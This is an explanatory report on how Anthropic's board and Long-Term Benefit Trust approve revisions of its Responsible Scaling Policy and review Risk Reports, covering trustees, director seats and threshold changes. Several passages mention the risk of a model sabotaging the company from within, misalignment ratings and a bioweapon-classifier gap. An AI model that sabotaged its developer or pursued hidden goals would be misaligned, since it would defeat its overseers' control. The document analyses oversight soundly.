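# How Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust approve and oversee the Responsible Scaling Policy

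## What are the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic uses that term for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or fundamentally destabilizing global systems. Executives carry out the policy under a board of directors, which oversees the company as any corporate board would. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chose most of the directors. The trustees are not directors and do not manage the company.

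The RSP's method has changed since 2023. Versions 1 and 2 used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. Anthropic also publicly committed, and restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, in force since February 24, 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to this regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might find it impossible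 to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but relies more on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which the company grades itself, and on Risk Reports, published every three to six months. A Risk Report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary from an AI policy institute, the reports let the company signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Because the policy now leaves to judgment some questions that fixed levels settled in advance, it matters more who has to approve those judgments.

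### The public benefit corporation

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people with the right to sue them. Directors often receive part of their pay in stock. Lawyers disagree about whether such directors may put the interests of customers or the public ahead of the stockholders' returns. In its 2023 account of the Trust, Anthropic took no position on that question but argued that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests regardless.

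Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law expressly permits its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter). Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity. The board may therefore consider harm to outsiders when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a model, even if holding it back would cost the company money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes this balancing as a legal requirement. That sounds stronger than a permission, but a duty to balance still leaves the directors to decide how much weight to give each interest.

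Anthropic did not think this was enough. The form allows directors to serve the public but gives them no particular reason to do so, since the public cannot elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic described the problem as one of externalities, a transaction's good or bad effects on people who are not party to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Anthropic argued that the usual arrangements serve everyone else less well as externalities grow, and it expected those of AI to be larger than any before, in a field where the law had not caught up.

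Anthropic said at the time that it saw no conflict between public benefit and commercial success in most day-to-day decisions, and did not expect the Trust to intervene in them. The argument applied mainly to rarer, more extreme events. For example, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attack by nation-states, when they might otherwise put being first to market above everything else.

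### The Trust and its stock

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early description of the trust's legal design. The three lawyers worked on the design as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well placed to know the terms but hardly neutral about them. Their summary matters because, as of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

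Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees act for a stated purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries, as in most trusts. They must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its public mission and the interests of those it affects, which is also the company's own purpose. The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. The trust agreement instead assigns enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Besides the five voting trustees, the trust has a non-voting Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law.

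The trustees' power over the company comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Anthropic first outlined the idea, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. At the close of its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock. The stock entitles the Trust to elect and remove certain directors and to receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. It carries no vote on general stockholder matters and, under the 2026 terms, no economic rights, so the Trust earns nothing on it if Anthropic's value rises. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports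 that a reverse split in September 2026 reduced the class to a single share, which still elects a majority of the board.

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. It reasoned that a young company works best with few parties to satisfy, that checks matter more as the company's effects on the world grow, and that starting gradually would leave room to fix problems with an experimental structure. The board then had five seats, and the Trust would elect one director at first, later two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised, with a majority guaranteed within four years.

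The dates are known because AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI companies, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. Its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says the Trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third, which gave it a majority, in November 2024. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the post quoted the rule for the last step, which was to take effect on May 24, 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The funding condition was met first, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024, and the Trust gained the right to a majority about two and a half years before the 2027 date. AI Lab Watch also notes that the Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but the announcement came in May 2024.

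The trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers regularly judge them. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then. Before electing a trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the company's management has no vote.

Under a separate agreement, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense far out of proportion to the benefit. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

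### The seven seats on the board

The board has since grown from five seats to seven, and the Trust elects four of them. The S-1 of October 2026 sets out a new method for electing the other three, tied to Anthropic's stock market listing.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the charter, describes how stockholders elected three directors before the listing. Holders of common stock elected two, co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, which investors receive in private funding rounds, elected the third. That seat dates from the Series C round, when Anthropic promised its investors their own director in the same set of changes that created the Trust's stock.

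Under the terms in the S-1, the Trust still elects a majority of the board, and a general stockholder vote fills the remaining seats. Outside investors have no seat of their own to fill. Immediately before the offering closes, Anthropic is to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote, which is enough to decide the election for every seat the Trust does not fill.

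The Trust had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors, but in early October 2026 one of those four seats had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others, so the Trust's directors were not a majority. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, as a director without a conflict of interest, the deciding vote in a tie.

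### Four kinds of power

Accounts of Anthropic's governance often use the word "oversight" for several different roles that the board and the Trust have in relation to the RSP. A body may have to approve a decision, have a right to be consulted on it, only have to be informed of it, or have the power to elect and remove the people who make it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, contains examples of the first three.

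Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to select the outside experts who formally review a Risk Report, so the Trust can block a selection. It has no veto over changes to the RSP, which the board approves "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees can object before the board decides, but the board can still adopt the change. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Trust with their decision. The trustees can also elect and remove four of the directors, so they can replace one if they dislike how that director has voted on the policy.

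The board approves changes to the RSP in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic also consults the board when choosing outside reviewers, but the Trust must approve the choice.

The Trust's right to elect directors comes from the company's charter, which the board cannot rewrite on its own, but its rights over Risk Reports and reviewers come from the RSP, a voluntary policy that the board can amend. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust regular briefings, the power to request an external review and the power to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A later version could remove these rights by the same procedure, even if the trustees objected.

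For most purposes, the Trust acts through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. They can advise, and they can change who sits on the board. Replacing a director is a slow way to respond to a decision about a model that may be weeks from release. Anthropic expected the Trust to work less through removals than through directors anticipating them. The company expected the board to keep making the important decisions, but to make them differently because a majority of its members would answer to the trustees as well as the stockholders.

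## Who approved each version of the policy, and under what rule?

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since it published version 1.0 in September 2023, and its rules required the board to approve each revision in consultation with the Trust. Directors elected by the Trust were a majority of the board for at most three of those revisions, all in April and May 2026. They were not a majority in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard, or in February 2026, when it gave up its commitment to keep risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

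### The amendment rule

Under version 1.0, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a first step in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change. The board then approves it in consultation with the Trust. The new wording no longer says explicitly that the board consults the Trust before approving a change, though this probably matters little.

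Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" (the Trust). Version 3.4 repeats this sentence. Neither version defines consultation or requires Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice or the directors' votes. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a change until it is in force.

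Dario Amodei, the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy and then votes on them as a director. Daniela Amodei, the president, was chairing the board by October 2026, according to Anthropic's S-1.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 exempts minor edits from board approval, so even the typo corrections in version 3.4 needed it. This matters because Anthropic has called changes of some substance "minor". It described version 2.1 as "minor updates", for example, but in that version it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

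The threshold for automated AI research is more important, because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which can make an external review mandatory and trigger Anthropic's commitments about competitors. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.1, the test was instead whether either Anthropic's models could take over the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

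Version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to satisfy by requiring that the doubling also be measured against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic explained in the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic may have intended this under the earlier wording too.

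Anthropic makes other decisions without bringing the board an amendment. Version 1.0 required the board to approve the capability tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 2.0 because its best tests changed too often. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Anthropic must share its Frontier Safety Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but it can change the roadmap's goals without amending the RSP. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 19, 2026, the company removed a goal on internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) because it had met the goal early. Anthropic could also lower a goal this way, though it says it will strive not to do so simply because it has fallen short.

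Anthropic itself has not always been clear about which changes require an amendment. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks that version 1.0 specified for testing a model's autonomy. On one reading of the policy, this change required an amendment, which Anthropic had not made. The company judged the risk minimal and removed the ambiguity in version 2.0.

### Who was serving at each revision

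The Trust began in 2023 with five trustees: Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Kanika Bahl, head of the development nonprofit Evidence Action; Zachary Robinson, from the effective altruism movement; and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who now chairs the Trust. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

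Richard Fontaine became the next trustee in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic said he would bring national security experience. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined the trust and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive, and Chris Stubbs was appointed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment confirms that Cuéllar was still a trustee when Bernanke joined.

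When Anthropic published version 1.0, the directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Razavi held the preferred stockholders' seat. Muehlhauser left in 2024, before version 2.0, but the exact date is unclear. In May 2024 the Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. The Trust's second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined in late May 2025, two weeks after version 2.2 took effect. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, followed on February 13, 2026.

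It is also unclear exactly when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic announced that his arrival gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority, and listed Kreps among his fellow directors. Narasimhan must therefore have joined after Liddell and before Kreps's resignation in May, which left the Trust's fourth seat vacant.

| Version | Main change | Trustees (? = uncertain) | Directors (? = uncertain) | Elected by the Trust |
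|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | First policy | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah | Both Amodeis, Muehlhauser, Razavi | 0 of 4 |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Capability thresholds and reports; tests no longer fixed in advance | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Both Amodeis, Kreps, Razavi | 1 of 4 |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Both Amodeis, Kreps, Razavi | 1 of 4 |
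| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Both Amodeis, Kreps, Razavi | 1 of 4 |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Kreps, Liddell, Razavi | 3 of 6 |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause made explicit | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Kreps, Liddell, Narasimhan (?), Razavi | 3 of 6 or 4 of 7 |
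| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | New rights for the Trust over briefings and external review | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Kreps, Liddell, Narasimhan (?), Razavi | 3 of 6 or 4 of 7 |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Kreps (?), Liddell, Narasimhan, Razavi | 3 of 6 or 4 of 7 |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports | Bernanke (?), Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan, Razavi | 3 of 6 |
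| No new version, October 2026 | None | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Stubbs | Both Amodeis, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan, Razavi | 3 of 6 |

Version 3.4 is the latest known version. In October 2026 the Trust and the board each had one vacancy. The membership of either may have changed by December, because Anthropic listed its shares in November.

### The insider exclusion in version 2.2

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, expert employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights counted as sophisticated. The standard therefore no longer covered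 an engineer with that access who stole a model for money, with no government involved. Eight days after this change, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 then addressed. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the level of risk much. The second danger was a model that could automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. Anthropic feared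 that the model itself might sabotage the company from within, which would not require theft.

Critics objected that Anthropic had relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. The objection is fair, because Anthropic's reasons concern the threats themselves and would have applied equally on March 31, when the company published version 2.1 without changing the insider rule. Even if the revision was sensible, the policy did not bind Anthropic very tightly if the company could revise a standard in the week before it applied.

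It is harder to judge whether excluding these insiders from the standard was sensible. The argument about weapons depends on few employees having access, and Anthropic did not give the number in the changelog. Controls on employees also help against hackers whom the standard still covers, because a criminal group that takes over an engineer's account gains that engineer's access. But the exclusion did not require Anthropic to remove any existing controls.

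When version 2.2 took effect, Kreps was the only one of the four directors whom the Trust had elected, although it was already entitled to elect three. Anthropic's changelog explains the change but does not record how the directors voted, what the trustees advised or whether anyone disagreed. The change revised a footnote that determined which thieves the new safeguards had to stop, though the company called it a "minor revision" on its website.

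### Giving up absolute risk standards in version 3.0

Version 3.0 replaces the old absolute commitment with two lists for each dangerous capability, one of what Anthropic plans to do itself and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company wrote that it could not "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the second list.

The gap between the lists is widest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyze all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment, and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review. Anthropic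 could do all of this and still fall short of the security it recommends.

Anthropic called the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

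An appendix retains some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

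None of these commitments applies when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic rewrote the policy to address. The commitments for other scenarios depend on knowing which one applies, and Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not know enough to tell.

Critics of the rewrite saw the abandoned commitment as the point of the whole policy. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before facing the situation that was supposed to make the promise unworkable. Every leading developer can also use the same reasoning, and if each continues because the others would, no one stops.

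Anthropic has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. A commitment that the company would break under pressure protects nobody and would mislead governments that might otherwise act. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies. Anthropic presented the rewrite partly as a way to increase transparency and accountability. But disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, whereas the old commitment, if kept, would have worked without anyone else's help. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic would have stopped, and whether that would have slowed anyone else.

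After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the current text, the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider" a pause to improve safety even where the appendix does not require one. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic decides when it applies.

The board that had to approve version 3.0 had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Liddell had joined eleven days earlier. If all six voted, the three elected by stockholders could not have passed the rewrite alone unless the chief executive already had the tie-breaking vote that loops found in the October 2026 charter. So at least one director elected by the Trust probably supported it, though neither the policy nor its changelog records a vote.

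Less can be inferred about the trustees. Bahl and Robinson left and Cuéllar joined about five weeks before version 3.0 took effect, so Anthropic may have consulted the old trustees, the new ones or both, depending on when the consultation began. In Anthropic's announcement of their departure, Bahl praised how seriously the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson said he was impressed by how well their commitment had endured. Neither mentioned the coming rewrite, though departing trustees would be unlikely to criticize the company in its own press release. The changelog entry for version 3.0 refers readers to Anthropic's explanation and does not give the trustees' advice.

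The Trust could not have blocked the version 3.0 rewrite, but under that version it can block some later decisions. Both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that going ahead adds little to the risk other developers already create.

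## What do the board and the Trust do when a model's risks are assessed?

Under both version 2 and version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead with it. Version 2 required them to inform the board and the Trust before a release, while version 3 requires only that they do so promptly after approving a report.

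### Capability Reports under version 2

Under version 2, Anthropic's staff compared each notably more capable model with the policy's capability thresholds. If they believed the model was well short of a threshold, they wrote a Capability Report, which set out the test results, argued that existing safeguards were enough and made deployment recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. When a model needed stricter safeguards, staff also wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the new protections met the required standard, and the same two executives decided whether they did.

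If the executives chose to deploy the model, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and the Trust before going ahead. Version 2.2 did not give either body a vote at this point or set a minimum time for them to read the documents. The directors could still have intervened, because a board has authority over its chief executive regardless of the RSP. The trustees could have objected, but Anthropic did not have to wait for their response.

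Anthropic followed this procedure in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give novices serious help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Version 2.2 of the policy required it to check that the model did not need stricter safeguards. The decision to activate ASL-3 was up to Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who was then Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust were entitled to see the reports before the release, but Anthropic did not need their approval for the activation.

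The new safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that block conversations about making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Directors and trustees who rely on the company's own account of its safeguards are unlikely to catch a mistake the company has missed.

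The executives' decisions also came to depend more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced Capability Reports with Risk Reports.

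### Risk Reports under version 3

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) assigned the internal critique to separate reviewers, but the current version requires only comprehensive internal feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They must include the internal feedback in what they send to the board and the Trust, so directors and trustees can see where Anthropic's staff found the report's argument weak.

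This table shows the role of each body under version 3.4.

| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after the executives approve it | Receives it after the executives approve it |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Judging a report "significantly redacted" | Can do so alone | Can do so alone |
| Requesting an external review | No stated right | Can request one |
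| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic consults it | Must approve |
| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | No stated right | Regular |
| Staff reports of noncompliance | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of serious cases | No stated right |

A Capability Report concerned a particular model, but a Risk Report covers many models and does not accompany each release, so the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a release months before the next report. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already publicly analyzed, the company must publish an analysis of the model's risks when it deploys it. For a riskier model that it uses only internally, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognizing the greater risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to send these separate analyses to the board or the Trust, though the Trust's briefings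 should include much of the same information.

Each Risk Report must also discuss whether certain decisions made since the previous report to use models internally still seem reasonable. The board and the Trust can learn from a bad decision this way, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

### When both bodies must approve

The exception is a decision in which the marginal risk argument plays a "major role". The board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, it must add material to the report even when it justifies going ahead only "partly" by marginal risk, including a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

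The policy does not define a "major role" or say who decides whether an argument has one. In practice, the executives who approve the report probably decide first. They have a reason to present marginal risk as a supporting point, since they can then proceed without two further approvals. But they cannot easily hide the argument, because the board and the Trust both receive the report and at least 200 employees must be able to read it without redactions. A director, trustee or employee could therefore challenge how the executives characterized it.

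It is also unclear what would happen if the board or the Trust refused to approve a Risk Report. The report may cover models that customers have used for months, and the policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw those models or only hold back new ones.

The case had probably not arisen by August 2026. Anthropic rated none of the risks in its second Risk Report above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that considers its models' risks low in absolute terms has little need to argue that other companies' models are just as dangerous. No public record shows the board or the Trust approving a report based on that argument.

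### External review and the Trust's new powers

Under version 3.0, the Trust and the board both had only a consulting role in outside review. Under version 3.2, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one. The review may be public or private, so outsiders may not know that the trustees requested it. The trustees also approve reviewers, so they can reject one they consider too friendly to the company, but they can't appoint their own choice.

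The Trust's third new right is to receive regular briefings on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. This right may matter most in practice, because trustees who first learn about a model from a finished report have little time to influence the decision. The policy does not specify how often the briefings take place.

Unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is required only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has found to be "highly capable". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that a report is significantly redacted. The trustees cannot declare a model highly capable, but they can request a review of any Risk Report.

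Outside reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The board and the Trust may therefore have to consider a report before the reviewers have commented, which would be awkward if they had to approve a marginal risk argument. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing the outside review first, and may later require this.

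Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. It also requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms. The unredacted report must go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before, because Anthropic considers some information too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

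### Reports of noncompliance

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient. The recipients include at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

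The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. The policy gives the Trust no equivalent right. The trustees would have to learn of a violation through their briefings, from a director or by using their general right to request information.

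The duty to notify the board promptly applies to reports from staff. If engineers found and fixed a problem such as the classifier gap without anyone filing a report, this clause would not require Anthropic to tell the board. The company would still have to disclose a noteworthy lapse in its safeguards in the next Risk Report, as it did with the gap in August 2026.

Anthropic also reviews its own compliance and, about once a year, commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The outside review does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were sound. The lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 were small. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

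### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The report covered its models as of July 15, the earliest date that version 3.4 allowed. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own, from "very low" to "low". It also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be greater because of the classifier gap. It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had begun to reach the maximum score on its best tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers how the company reviews a model before using it internally, and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

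Anthropic had not found that any of these models crossed the AI research threshold, so the policy did not require an outside review. The Next Web and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* both noted that the Trust had not requested one either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still reviewed two sections. It had also reviewed the automated research section of the first Risk Report, from February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion there.

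METR published its review of the August misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. However, the RSP would not allow a veto in a full external review, where reviewers may publish anything except what they must withhold to protect confidential information.

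The second review, in November, was more critical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In the public report, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with a sentence in the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

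Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, which was slightly below two and, the company thought, more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. But the public did not learn how close the call was. The RSP entitles the board and the Trust to the underlying report, so if Anthropic followed its procedure, they had known since August that the company might already have passed the threshold.

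### The AI research threshold in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock market filings, which show how its position changed in the following months. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

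Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and did not attribute it to a model it already had. The RSP allows this because the threshold can be met if Anthropic expects the required doubling in the pace of AI progress, even if it has not yet observed it. A day earlier, Anthropic had written of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they leave a gap in the rules for outside review, which apply to Risk Reports that cover highly capable models. Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold without identifying such a model.

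The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on questions like this. The trustees could avoid the problem by requesting a review of the next Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish by mid-February 2027 to keep to its schedule. That report may be the first to need approval from both the board and the Trust. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry become much stricter at this threshold. If the company cannot meet them, it may have to rely more on the argument that its competitors are no safer.

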